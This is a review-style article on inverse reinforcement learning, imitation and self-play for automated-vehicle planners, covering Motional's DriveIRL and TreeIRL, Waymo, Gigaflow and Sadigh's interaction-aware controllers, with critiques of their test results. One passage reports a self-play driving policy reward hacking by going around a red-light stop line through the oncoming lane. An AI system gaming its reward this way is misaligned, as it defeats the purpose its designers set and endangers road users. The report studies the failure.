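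Another source of data is the moments when drivers overrule the car. In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) worked with a cruise control that sets its speed from map data, slowing down for curves and lower limits. When the driver presses a pedal, the software records the correction as starting earlier, because people react late. It extends the correction backwards by half its length, up to three seconds' worth of road. It then averages the corrected speed with its own, because people also tend to overreact. If the car takes a bend at 50 km/h and the driver pushes it to 60, it will take the bend at about 55 next time. The driver can then correct the speed again or, by doing nothing, in effect accept it.

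In a simulator study with 43 regular users of driver assistance, satisfaction rose and drivers intervened less often. Schwager and colleagues criticise most work on personalisation for measuring only how well a model copies manual driving, but this study asked the drivers whether they liked the result. The method accepts whatever drivers choose, so it learns to speed if someone always sets the cruise control 5 km/h above the limit.

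Earlier road data from the same research had shown that drivers intervene repeatedly at particular bends but not at similar ones. A reward function with one set of weights has trouble representing this, because it gives two bends the same score whenever their features are the same. Schwager and colleagues instead store a separate speed for each stretch of road. Their car can therefore learn what a driver wants on the way to work, but it has no stored speeds for a new route, where a learned reward function would be most useful.

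## Motional's planners on Las Vegas streets

Researchers tested most of the reward functions described so far on recordings or in simulators. Motional, a driverless-taxi company backed by Hyundai, used one to choose how a car drove in city traffic. In *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022) describe the company's DriveIRL as the first planner to use a reward function inferred by IRL on crowded city streets. They tested it on the Las Vegas Strip, where traffic is heavy and other drivers often cut in.

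DriveIRL generates candidate trajectories, removes the unsafe ones and scores the rest. It learns only how to score them, because engineers can write rules for feasible trajectories and likely collisions more easily than for the trade-off between speed and clearance.

The generator applies a range of constant accelerations along the planned route, from hard braking at 5 m/s² to speeding up at 1.5 m/s². If the car is off the centre line, every candidate curves back to it, which helps limit the compounding errors of behaviour cloning. A typical scene yields 50 to 150 candidates. On average over six seconds, the candidate nearest to the human driver's real trajectory was 0.31 metres from it, including a penalty for differences in heading, and the candidate DriveIRL chose was 1.22 metres away. In ordinary traffic, the generator usually produced a good option, and most of the error came from DriveIRL's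 choice among the candidates.

### The safety filter

A safety filter is a rule-based check that removes trajectories judged unsafe. DriveIRL applies its filter before the learned part chooses a trajectory. The filter assumes that the car follows a candidate trajectory for one second and then brakes at 2.5 m/s², while all other vehicles brake at 3.5 m/s² from the start. It keeps the candidate only if the distance to the vehicle ahead never falls below 1.5 metres.

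Suppose both cars are travelling at 10 m/s and the candidate holds that speed. The following car covers 10 metres in the first second and another 10²/(2 × 2.5) = 20 metres while braking. The car ahead stops in 10²/(2 × 3.5), or about 14.3 metres. The gap therefore shrinks by 15.7 metres, so it must start at about 17 metres to leave 1.5 metres to spare. This calculation ignores the filter's limit on jerk, which delays full braking by about 0.7 seconds and adds about 3.5 metres.

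A car can be closer than 17 metres if it is already slowing down. If a cut-in leaves a gap of 10 metres, a candidate that brakes at 2 m/s² during the first second passes the check, and one that holds speed fails. In the earlier cut-in example, the filter would remove trajectory C regardless of its learned reward score, which is the kind of protection needed when a reward function is learned from uneventful driving.

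The assumption about the car ahead looks optimistic, since a car can brake at 7 m/s² or more on a dry road, but the filter also assumes that the automated vehicle brakes gently. With a gap of 17 metres and the car ahead braking at 7 m/s², the automated vehicle could still stop in time by braking at about 3.5 m/s² after the first second. The filter protects less against a driver about to cut in from the next lane, because it measures the distance to the vehicle ahead.

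### What the scorer learned

The scorer is a neural network with about 88,700 parameters. It uses six hand-designed groups of features: time to collision, the distance and speed of the car ahead, maximum jerk, maximum sideways acceleration, compliance with the speed limit, and how smoothly a candidate continues the car's movement from the past second. Training uses the maximum entropy formula, with the sum taken over the candidates.

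Skilled drivers collected the data in Motional's own cars. Phan-Minh and colleagues extracted 182,032 scenes of 11 seconds each, about 556 hours in all, and used three fifths of them for training. They left out lane changes because they mainly wanted the planner to learn how to follow other cars. The car never moved in 29 per cent of the scenes.

A human's trajectory rarely coincides with any candidate, so the researchers trained the scorer to prefer the nearest one. Before selecting the nearest candidate, they removed any that might be unsafe. When they skipped this step, collisions in simulation rose from 1 to 36 per 1,000 scenes. A candidate can closely match a careful driver's trajectory and still hit the car ahead, so closeness to human driving was a poor guide to safety even for choosing training examples.

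The researchers removed one group of features at a time and ran the planner through 1,000 simulated scenes to find out what each group contributed. Removing time to collision raised the number of scenes with a collision from 1 to 55. Removing the features that link a candidate to the past second lowered the comfort score from 0.84 to 0.70. The other removals produced between 1 and 5 collisions, too few to rank those features by safety. Removing maximum jerk brought the car 9 centimetres closer to the human's path on average, which Phan-Minh and colleagues consider insignificant, but nearly doubled the rate of tailgating.

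In a separate test on 3,000 scenes, the filter cut the collision rate from 0.3 to 0.1 per cent and tailgating from 1.7 to 0.6 per cent, but slightly reduced comfort. The intelligent driver model, the standard car-following formula, collided in 0.5 per cent of the scenes and strayed about twice as far from the human driver's path as either version of DriveIRL.

In the road test, DriveIRL drove 8.8 miles of an 11-mile route without the filter. The safety driver, an employee ready to take the wheel, intervened twice because of the car's behaviour and otherwise only where the test rules required it, such as at construction zones. With the filter, the car drove 6.9 of 8.5 miles and needed only the required interventions. This result is encouraging, but the test was short. Even if the filter had made no difference, there was about a one in five chance that the car would drive 6.9 miles without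 an intervention caused by its behaviour.

### Searching for candidates

In *TreeIRL*, Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) traced many of DriveIRL's difficulties to its generator. The generator proposes much the same accelerations in every situation, so most candidates brake or speed up too much for the scene. The filter may then remove all the sensible candidates, or even every candidate, leaving the scorer with no good option.

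Motional's planner, TreeIRL, generates candidates by Monte Carlo tree search, which the Go program AlphaGo made famous. Every half-second, the car can apply one of five jerk values, from −2 to 2 m/s³. Over eight seconds, these 16 choices allow about 150 billion sequences, and the search can examine only a tiny share of them.

It runs for 400 rounds. Each round starts from the present and follows actions that earlier rounds have tried until it reaches a new one. The program estimates how that action would turn out by letting the intelligent driver model control the car for the rest of the eight seconds. It then updates the average value of every action on the way there. At each step it follows the action with the highest value of

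Q + 0.2 √((N + 1)/(n + 1))

where Q is the action's average value so far, n is how often the search has tried it, and N is how often it has tried all five actions from that point. (A tiny random term breaks ties.) After 24 tries in total, an untried action has a bonus of 1.0, and one tried 15 times has a bonus of 0.25. The search therefore keeps returning to actions that worked well but still samples the others. At the end, the program collects 100 candidates, starting with the branches it visited most, and the scorer picks one.

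Tomov and colleagues chose much of this design for speed, because the car needs a new plan at least every 100 milliseconds. A version that relied throughout on a neural network trained by reinforcement learning took 912 milliseconds on a laptop processor, while the version they adopted took 10.

The values in the search come from a reward function that engineers wrote by hand. It penalises jerk, acceleration, departures from the speed limit, coming within 2 metres of the car ahead, and collisions. For example, a plan loses 1.8 points before scaling for half a second of braking at 3 m/s², and 90 for half a second in collision at a speed difference of 3 m/s. The engineers therefore set the main trade-off between progress and safety, which IRL was supposed to infer from human drivers. The scorer, trained on 1,360 hours of expert driving, then selects the most human-like of the 100 candidates.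 Tomov and colleagues suggest that a learned reward could one day replace the hand-written one.

The search also penalizes collisions heavily, whereas DriveIRL's filter rejects any trajectory that fails its check. The search will usually visit a candidate that leads to a collision only a few times before dropping it, but no separate rule excludes it.

### Seven thousand simulations

Tomov and colleagues compared the planners on 7,051 scenes from human driving in Las Vegas. In each 20-second simulation, the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. The researchers counted only collisions that the planner could have avoided by slowing down.

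| Measure | Tree search alone | DriveIRL | DriveIRL with filter | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scenes: collision rate | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All scenes: progress relative to the human | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| All scenes: comfort | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| All scenes: distance from the human's position (m) | 3.82 | 3.53 | 3.56 | 3.75 |
| 134 hard cut-ins: collision rate | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
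| 134 hard cut-ins: comfort | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 134 hard cut-ins: distance from the human's position (m) | 6.60 | 5.50 | 3.30 | 5.28 |

Across all the scenes, the collision rates are too similar to rank the planners. On the 134 hard cut-ins, where another car suddenly appeared a short distance ahead, TreeIRL collided far less often than tree search alone. This is good evidence that the learned scorer improves safety as well as comfort, since both planners generate candidates in the same way. DriveIRL with its filter collided slightly less often than TreeIRL, a difference of only about four scenes, but braked less comfortably.

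Over all scenes, both versions of DriveIRL stayed closer to the human driver's position than TreeIRL did, and in the hard cut-ins the filtered version was closer by about 2 metres. Distance is a crude measure of human-likeness, because a car that leaves a traffic light one second late may stay several metres behind the recording while driving normally. But the researchers chose this measure, and it doesn't support ranking TreeIRL first.

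A second, more detailed simulator ran the company's complete driving software through 717 difficult scenes. TreeIRL and the filtered DriveIRL each had front collisions in 3 per cent of them. TreeIRL ran fewer red lights than the filtered DriveIRL, but it spent an average of 5.0 seconds per scene above the speed limit, compared with 2.1.

### Counting takeovers

The researchers then tested all four planners on public roads in and around Las Vegas. A takeover occurs when the safety driver resumes manual control. The number of takeovers in the table is the mileage divided by the published miles per takeover.

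| Road test | Tree search alone | DriveIRL | DriveIRL with filter | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven by the software | 115.8 | 64.3 | 87.9 | 268.4 |
| Miles per safety takeover | 7.7 | 1.4 | 6.8 | 17.9 |
| Safety takeovers | 15 | 45 | 13 | 15 |
| To avoid hitting the car ahead | 2 | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Because of a cut-in | 0 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| To avoid a traffic-light violation | 6 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
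| Other | 7 | 0 | 3 | 11 |

Tomov and colleagues write that TreeIRL was nearly a hundred times safer than DriveIRL. That figure fits only the takeovers to avoid hitting the car ahead, which DriveIRL needed every 2.6 miles and TreeIRL never needed in 268 miles. Even for these takeovers, the mileage is too small to establish a hundredfold difference, because a planner that needed one every 90 miles on average would have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 268 miles without any. Across all safety takeovers, the improvement is about twelvefold.

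Much of that improvement doesn't require tree search. Adding the filter to DriveIRL increased the distance between takeovers almost fivefold, and TreeIRL increased it by a further factor of 2.6. But the filter also slowed DriveIRL down, and testers marked it as driving too slowly once every 2.8 miles, compared with once every 134 miles for TreeIRL.

The three named causes account for all of DriveIRL's takeovers but only 4 of TreeIRL's 15. The causes of the other 11 would be useful to know, because TreeIRL may have solved the problems its designers were watching for but still have others.

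Safety drivers took over when they thought the car was behaving unsafely, and in the researchers' simulations of those moments, a substantial number did not end in a collision. Tomov and colleagues regard this as partly a strength, since a passenger's sense of safety matters too. But the number of takeovers then depends on the safety driver's confidence in the planner as well as on how the planner drives. After several bad moments with one planner, a driver may intervene earlier the next time.

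The testers' impressions did not always match the measurements. TreeIRL went 13.4 miles between moments that testers marked as jerky, compared with 2.8 for tree search alone. But brake taps, which the researchers computed from the car's logged motion, occurred about once per mile with both planners. A classifier trained to detect mildly uncomfortable braking found it least often in the unfiltered DriveIRL. The testers could still be right, since people may notice things that a threshold on jerk misses, but their impressions can't replace measurements.

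The planners also differed in how they turned the chosen trajectory into commands for the car. Both versions of DriveIRL used a slower program, which had given them better results, while TreeIRL and tree search alone used a faster one. Some of the gap between the two pairs may therefore come from delays after planning. The cleanest comparison is between TreeIRL and tree search alone, which shared everything except the learned scorer. Miles per takeover rose from 7.7 with tree search alone to 17.9 with TreeIRL, a difference that chance alone would seldom produce if routes and safety drivers were comparable.

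All these results concern lane following. TreeIRL controlled only the car's speed along the centre of its lane, and the researchers left lane changes to future work. Everyone who rated the driving was inside the car. The driver who cut in and the driver behind, who had to respond whenever the car braked, could not report how its behaviour looked to them. Asking such drivers requires a different kind of experiment.

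Motional has since moved further towards machine learning. Its technical post describes a newer planner that combines predicting other road users' movements with planning the car's own. The planner still generates and ranks candidates, but its training includes closed-loop reinforcement learning, and the company calls it a step towards a system learned end to end. Motional announced in January 2026 that it would launch a commercial driverless service later that year, according to Tech Brew's *Hyundai-backed AV company Motional gets back on the road* (2026). According to Motional's *Put to the Test*, independent and partner safety reviews ahead of that launch are complete.

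### Waymo's mixture of imitation and reward

DriveIRL's filter and TreeIRL's search deal with danger while the car is driving. Researchers at Waymo, Google's sister company, tried to build caution into the policy during training. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined two aims in one objective:

expected total reward + λ × average log-probability of the human's actions

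The second term is behaviour cloning, weighted by λ. The reward is deliberately simple. It is zero until the car comes within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge, then becomes more negative as the distance shrinks. It does not need a formula for natural driving, because the planner learns that from the recordings. In rare situations, where the recordings offer little guidance, the reward dominates.

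The researchers had more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, split into ten-second segments. A classifier ranked the segments by how likely a collision or near miss would be if one of Waymo's planners drove them. The researchers then trained policies on the riskiest tenth and counted a failure whenever the car hit something or left the road.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes (%) | Failures, all scenes (%) | Progress along the route relative to the human (%) |
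|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8 | 3.6 | 98 |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.2 | 2.5 | 97 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.3 | 5.6 | 71 |
| Imitation with reinforcement learning | 2.6 | 2.8 | 88 |

In closed-loop imitation, the policy drives in simulation during training, so it is trained on situations that result from its own errors. This was the combined method's strongest rival on the hardest scenes, where the combined method failed 38 per cent less often. On the full set of scenes, closed-loop imitation had the lower failure rate, but the difference was no larger than the variation between training runs of the same method. Adding a reward therefore helped mainly in the rare cases it was meant for.

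The recordings were needed because reinforcement learning alone produced swerves and abrupt changes of speed. In one scene, the car slowed down in an intersection and another vehicle hit it from behind. Lu and colleagues warn that such policies may be technically safe but struggle to make progress where drivers have to coordinate.

The combined policy has the same problem, but milder. It covered only 88 per cent of the distance the human drove. In a sample of 40 of its failures, 15 were collisions in which another vehicle ran into it after it had departed from the recorded driving, compared with 6 of 40 for closed-loop imitation. The other vehicles were replaying recordings and couldn't brake, so real traffic would probably have avoided some of these collisions. But a car that drives slower than people expect still makes the drivers around it adjust. Adding a small reward for progress recovered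 much of the distance without a major loss of safety.

Waymo has since expanded its use of simulation. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that the industry is turning to AI systems that generate the simulated world itself, and that some experts doubt whether the resulting data mirror reality closely enough.

### Self-play without human drivers

Human recordings might be unnecessary if simulation takes little enough computing power. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy at Apple without human recordings. In their simulator, Gigaflow, up to 150 road users share a map, and copies of one neural network control all of them. The simulated road users drove a total of 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days.

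In Gigaflow, each road user receives rewards for reaching its destination and staying in lane, and penalties for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and harsh movements. The weights vary at random between road users, so some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against traffic. No road user can observe another's weights, so the policy has to learn to cope with all these kinds of driver. IRL looks for the weights that real drivers have, whereas Gigaflow covers a wide range of weights and leaves an engineer to pick a setting afterwards.

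The policy beat the best specialised planners on three simulation benchmarks, including two built from recordings of real traffic. In a test against copies of itself, it averaged 3 million kilometres between incidents. For reference, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues mention that American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. The comparison favours the policy because every car in that test had settings that put safety first. The team tested the policy only in simulation and bypassed most of the problem of sensor perception.

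Motional's results for Gigaflow look very different. In the 7,051 scenes, it left the drivable area in 11 per cent, met the comfort limits in only 38 per cent and ended up 8.4 metres from the human's position on average, more than twice as far as TreeIRL. Tomov and colleagues therefore did not test it on the road. However, they had to build their own version from the published description because Apple had released neither the code nor the trained network, so the results may reflect flaws in that version more than in the method.

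A later attempt in Estonia shows how hard the method is to reproduce. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies on a map of Tartu, where they hope to deploy them. Their two models scored 30 and 29 out of 100 on one standard benchmark, compared with Gigaflow's 93. The models' networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, and neither had more than 630 simulated years of driving experience, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500.

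Some of the failures came from the reward function. It penalised running a red light when the car crossed the stop line, which spanned only the lane entering the intersection. The policy sometimes drove around the line by using the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected, and most of the others arose because the benchmark defined a violation differently. Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking because the policy earns the reward in a way that defeats its purpose. A reward learned from human driving can contain errors too, but recordings of people stopping at red lights at least provide evidence against that manoeuvre.

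Even when the reward is sound, cars that learn only from one another through self-play can settle on customs that confuse other drivers. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports that planners trained this way had almost no at-fault collisions when driving among themselves but did worse in traffic that followed the intelligent driver model. According to the paper, Gigaflow's random weights helped narrow this gap, though engineers then have to find a suitable range for them.

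Another remedy is to add a little human data to self-play. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) first trained a small policy by behaviour cloning. They then ran self-play with a simple reward of +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, plus a penalty for departing from the cloned policy's choices. The penalty applies in the situations the new policy reaches in its own driving, so the human data somewhat influences its behaviour there too, though less reliably.

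With no human data, the policy caused a collision in 2.1 per cent of scenes in which the other road users replayed human movements. With 30 minutes of human driving, the figure fell to 0.7 per cent, and with three hours, to 0.6. An imitation model trained on 52 days of driving caused collisions in 1.6 per cent. The policy without human data tended to drive through narrow gaps, where the others waited. But the share of scenes in which the car left the road rose from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent with the half-hour of data. The baseline lacked Gigaflow's more elaborate rewards, so we can't tell from the experiment how much human data would improve Gigaflow.

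Other groups are divided on whether to use human data. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a large model of human driving to reward human-like behaviour during self-play, because divergence from human behaviour is one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. *SHRED* (2026) uses no human demonstrations and trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together, each with their own physics and rewards. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to policies that drive from images, also without human trajectories, but predicts that the most capable real-world policies will combine self-play with human data.

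If half an hour of recordings is enough to steer a policy towards local habits, the 1,360 hours used to train TreeIRL's scorer may be far more than the task requires. But the evidence that half an hour is enough comes from replayed recordings, in which other road users keep to their original paths whatever the car does. A policy can learn from these where people usually go, but not who will give way when it edges forward.

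## A car that plans around other drivers' reactions, tested with human drivers

In heavy traffic, a driver who needs to change lanes often edges towards the next lane until someone makes room. A planner that treats other cars as moving obstacles cannot do this, because it first predicts where they will go and then keeps out of their way. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) argued in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* that this approach makes automated vehicles defensive and hard for others to interpret. They built one of the first interaction-aware controllers, which model how other road users will respond to the vehicle's actions. Unlike in the planners described so far, the reward function learned through IRL describes the other driver, and the automated vehicle uses it to predict what that driver will do.

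### One optimisation inside another

Let x stand for the present positions and speeds of the two cars, c for the automated vehicle's steering and acceleration over the next few seconds, and h for the other driver's. The driver's reward is R_H and the automated vehicle's is R_C. For any plan c, the controller works out the driver's best response:

h*(c) = the h that maximises R_H(x, c, h)

It then chooses the plan that turns out best for the automated vehicle, given that response:

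c* = the c that maximises R_C(x, c, h*(c))

The controller therefore also has to solve the other driver's planning problem to evaluate each of its own plans. It carries out only the first step of the chosen plan, then repeats the whole calculation from the new positions.

Suppose the automated vehicle in the cut-in example is now the car cutting in. With weights of −1 on delay and −1 on risk, the driver behind does best to ease off. Suppose the automated vehicle has the same weights and shares the risk. Its reward for cutting in is then −1 if the driver eases off and −3 if the driver holds speed. Its reward for waiting for a later gap, with a delay of 2 and a risk of 0.5, is −2.5. A planner that predicts the driver will hold speed therefore waits, while the interaction-aware controller predicts that the driver will ease off, so it cuts in.

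Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower takes that move as given. Sadigh (2017) explains in her doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, why the researchers did not use a full game, in which each driver tries to influence the other without knowing what the other wants. No known method solves such games when actions are continuous. They may also have several equilibria, with no clear way to choose between them, and people don't solve games in everyday driving.

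Even the simplified problem is demanding, because steering and acceleration can take infinitely many values. The controller improves its plan in small steps, and for each step it needs to know how the driver's best response would shift if the plan changed slightly. At the best response, the slope of R_H with respect to h is zero. It must stay zero as c changes, which gives

dh*/dc = −(∂²R_H/∂h²)⁻¹ · ∂²R_H/∂h∂c

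Suppose the vehicle moves c units into the lane, the driver slows by h units, and the driver's reward is −h² − (c − h)². The first term penalizes slowing down, and the second penalizes slowing too little or too much for the intrusion. The second derivative with respect to h is −4 and the mixed derivative with respect to h and c is 2, so the formula gives ½, meaning the driver slows by another half unit for each further unit of intrusion. The controller can calculate this without solving the driver's problem again for every small change. However, small steps lead only to the best plan near the starting one.

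R_H is a weighted sum of five features: distance from the road's edges, distance from the middle of the lane, speed relative to the limit, alignment with the road, and closeness to the other car. The researchers learned the weights from one person's driving in a simulator, where the other cars were automated and followed fixed routes. That person could react to the other cars but could not influence them. The model assumes the same of every driver the controller meets.

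### Cutting in, blocking lanes and backing up

The optimisation produced several recognisable manoeuvres that nobody had programmed. When its goal was to get ahead quickly, the automated vehicle merged in front of the other driver and relied on that driver to brake. On a poster about the work, Sadigh and colleagues contrast this with a planner that treats the driver as a moving obstacle and merges behind. The researchers also rewarded the vehicle for affecting the driver in particular ways. To make the driver change lanes, it straddled two lanes, leaving only the third free. To make the driver go first at an intersection, it backed up slightly.

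A human driver who backs up at a four-way stop is making a gesture, but the model does not represent gestures. In the model, backing up moves the vehicle away from the other driver's path, which lowers that driver's predicted collision penalty until crossing becomes their best response. The optimisation does not account for legibility, which is whether a real driver would understand the movement in the same way.

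Sadigh tested these effects on ten people with at least two years' driving experience. The participants used a steering wheel and pedals but saw the road from above. In the control condition, the automated vehicle had a reward function much like the one learned from human driving. In the experimental conditions, its reward function had an extra term, such as a penalty on the square of the person's speed.

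All three effects appeared. People drove more slowly when the vehicle's reward favoured slowing them down (p < 0.0001), moved to the side it favoured, and more often crossed the intersection first. In the slowing scenario, their speeds did not match those of a simulated driver who followed the learned reward exactly. The results are good evidence that the controller can influence people's driving in a chosen way, but only weak evidence that the learned reward is accurate, since almost any model of driving predicts that people brake when a car pulls in front of them.

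A vehicle rewarded for slowing someone down is useful only as a demonstration. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) reports a more practical finding, that a controller that planned around a driver's reactions was more efficient than one that treated the person as a moving obstacle. That gain can inconvenience the other driver, and *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) proposes penalizing this inconvenience in the vehicle's reward.

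### When the driver doesn't respond as predicted

The controller's prediction assumes that the other driver knows what the car will do, that the car knows the driver's reward, and that the driver responds in the best possible way. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017), a survey of this line of research, states the first two assumptions.

Real drivers have to guess the vehicle's plan from its movements so far. Sadigh treats the guess as identical to the real plan on the grounds that the plan covers only a short time. But even over a few seconds, a one-second delay matters. A driver who brakes at 2 m/s² as soon as the manoeuvre begins will be 9 metres further back after three seconds than one who holds speed. If the driver takes a second to notice the manoeuvre, the difference is only 4 metres, and the gap is about a car's length shorter than the vehicle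 planned for.

The controller assumes that the driver responds perfectly, which leaves out the randomness that was part of learning the reward. In the cut-in example, the maximum entropy model gives the driver a 51 per cent chance of easing off and a 19 per cent chance of holding speed, but the controller plans as if easing off were certain. Cutting in would still be better on average here, but if holding speed led to a serious crash, a 19 per cent chance of it would rule the manoeuvre out. Sadigh names planning with the full range of likely responses as an important next step. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) later allowed for drivers who are not perfectly rational, and used a coarser long-term game to guide the short-term plan.

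The learned reward may also be wrong for a particular driver. In the example, a driver who gives risk less than half the weight of delay will hold speed, and the vehicle will cut in even though that driver won't make room. Sadigh acknowledges that some drivers are more aggressive than the learned model and would not brake, and that the same driver's behavior can change from one minute to the next, for instance when they look at a phone.

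Her remedy is to estimate the driver's reward during the encounter. The controller starts with a probability for each of several candidate rewards and updates it after every observed action:

new probability of a reward ∝ old probability × chance of the observed action under that reward

Suppose the vehicle starts by assigning equal probability to a driver being attentive, with a risk weight of −1, or distracted, with a risk weight of −0.3. It edges into the driver's lane and the driver holds speed. The maximum entropy model puts the probability of that response at 19 per cent for an attentive driver and 51 per cent for a distracted one, so the probability that the driver is attentive falls from 0.5 to about 0.27. If the vehicle had stayed in its own lane, both kinds of driver would probably have held their speed, and it would have learned almost nothing about which kind this was. Sadigh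 therefore added a term to the vehicle's reward for reducing its uncertainty, which makes it nudge into a lane or inch forward at an intersection to observe how the other driver responds.

Eight people aged 21 to 26 tried this version, sometimes paying attention and sometimes playing a game on a phone. The vehicle judged their attention more accurately when it probed than when it only watched. Averaged across both methods, the probability it assigned to a driver being attentive was 66 per cent for attentive drivers and 34 per cent for distracted ones. Probing is most dangerous with distracted drivers, the people it is meant to detect, because they may not react at all. The vehicle usually retreated when it inferred distraction, but Sadigh reports that in some cases it came dangerously close to the other car or hit it. She attributes this to a reward that did not balance safety and progress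 well enough.

All of this concerns a single encounter. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* that controllers of this kind lose their influence because they assume people always respond to a manoeuvre in the same way. After an automated vehicle has merged in front of someone several times, that person may speed up to block it. In studies with 11 people facing a drone and 20 driving alongside a simulated automated vehicle, existing methods worked at first, but over more than 25 encounters people learned to avoid or ignore the robot. Commuters who met the same manoeuvre from a fleet every morning would have many chances to learn to do the same.

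### A small distance error can hide a crash

Researchers can check without a road test whether the learned reward predicts how real drivers behave. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, rebuilt Sadigh and colleagues' driver model from the published mathematics and code and compared its predictions with recordings of highway traffic. They first asked whether the model chose the same manoeuvre as the human, such as changing lane or following the car ahead. Asking whether it carried out the manoeuvre as a person would, with similar gaps and accelerations, made sense only if the choices matched.

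The model chose the right manoeuvre in only 40 per cent of predictions, and the way it carried out manoeuvres also didn't match the drivers' behaviour. This is a serious weakness for a controller whose plans depend on those predictions. The controller could still be safe, because constant replanning may let it recover from a wrong forecast. Siebinga and colleagues did not measure how these errors affect any particular controller. They suggest setting the largest acceptable error for each controller according to how well it drives with errors of that size.

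They checked the manoeuvre first because an average distance can hide the most important mistakes. Two cars 1.8 metres wide, each in the middle of adjacent 3.6-metre lanes, have 1.8 metres between their sides. A model that places one car 1.8 metres too close to the other predicts that they will scrape. That error is smaller than the 2.07-metre average error of Huang and colleagues' highway model, though much of their error may be along the road, where two metres usually matter less.

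Distance from a human's path is also a poor measure of how a manoeuvre feels to someone else. An automated vehicle may hesitate for half a second beside a merging driver and end up within a couple of metres of where a person would have been, but still leave that driver unsure who is going first.

### Judged by the other driver

In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) argue that developers rarely seek the views of the people these controllers are designed to interact with. Many tests use recorded trajectories, or simulated drivers whose reactions come from another model. When people do take part, they often meet the controller only once or a few times, and the researchers mainly want to show that it runs in real time. One of the most thorough earlier studies, by Li and colleagues, collected safety and comfort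 ratings and recorded brain activity from 24 people, but each person met the controller in only three trials. Studies that examine people's reactions closely usually use "automated" cars that follow a fixed script and don't react to anyone.

Scarì and colleagues propose judging a controller in four areas. *Interaction effect* is how the other driver feels after the encounter, including whether they feel safe. *Interaction perception* is how that driver interprets the vehicle's behaviour, and *interaction effort* is how much attention and work the encounter requires of them. *Interaction ability* is the vehicle's own performance, such as whether it completes a merge and how closely it follows a human trajectory. Most published evaluations cover only the last area. Scarì and colleagues don't specify how to weigh one area against another, and they don't intend the framework as a checklist.

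To try it out, they tested Sadigh and colleagues' controller on a motorway merge, using one measure from each area. Twenty people drove in ten pairs, each person wearing a virtual-reality headset and using a steering wheel and pedals. One car drove on a single-lane motorway while the other joined from a slip road. Cruise control brought both cars to the start of the merging lane at precisely set speeds and positions, and then the drivers took over. Headphones kept them from talking to each other.

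Although the researchers told the participants that they would meet only each other, the controller drove the other car in half of each person's 40 trials. Blue and yellow cars had human drivers, and green and grey ones were automated, but nobody told the participants what the colours meant. If they had known which cars were automated, their answers could have reflected their opinions of automation as well as how the cars moved. In earlier studies that Scarì and colleagues review, people often followed automated vehicles more closely or felt more comfortable around them because they assumed the vehicles were predictable.

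### What the twenty drivers experienced

There were 14 collisions, 3 between two people and 11 with the controller. Scarì and colleagues report this as about 1 per cent of trials with a human and 3 per cent with the controller, a difference that was not statistically significant. They counted each meeting between two participants twice, once for each driver. There were 200 such meetings and 400 with the controller, so the rates were 1.5 and 2.75 per cent. There were too few collisions to tell whether the controller was as safe as a person or crashed several times as often.

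The order in which the cars merged looked fairly normal. Participants on the motorway usually stayed ahead of the merging car, whether a person or the controller was driving it. When participants merged, how often they got in front depended on whether the other car was automated (p = 0.024), but Scarì and colleagues describe the difference as slight. They point out that someone who saw only these outcomes would conclude that the controller merged about as well as people do.

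The other measures were less favourable. Eye trackers in the headsets showed that participants spent significantly longer looking at the other car when it was automated, both on the motorway and on the slip road. The researchers interpret longer looking as higher workload. This is plausible, but they measured total looking time, not the share of the encounter spent looking, so a longer merge would also raise it. Participants could also recognise the automated cars by colour after a few trials, so some of the looking may have been learned caution, though that would still be a result of how those cars drove.

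Participants rated their safety throughout each trial with buttons on the steering wheel. When the merging car crossed the lane marking, they reported feeling safe less often and unsafe more often if the other car was automated. Scarì and colleagues stress this result for participants merging from the slip road. The difference may be larger than the ratings show, because the researchers excluded all trials that ended in a collision, most of which involved the controller.

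After the drive, 13 of the 20 participants said cars of different colours had behaved differently, and rated the difference at 3.75 out of 5 on average. One said the green car "didn't know what he wanted to do". Others described the automated cars as jerky, unpredictable, aggressive or reckless, while one called the yellow, human-driven car normal. Asking directly about colours may have prompted some of these answers. But the question didn't reveal which colours were automated, so it can't easily explain why so many of the complaints were about the green and grey cars.

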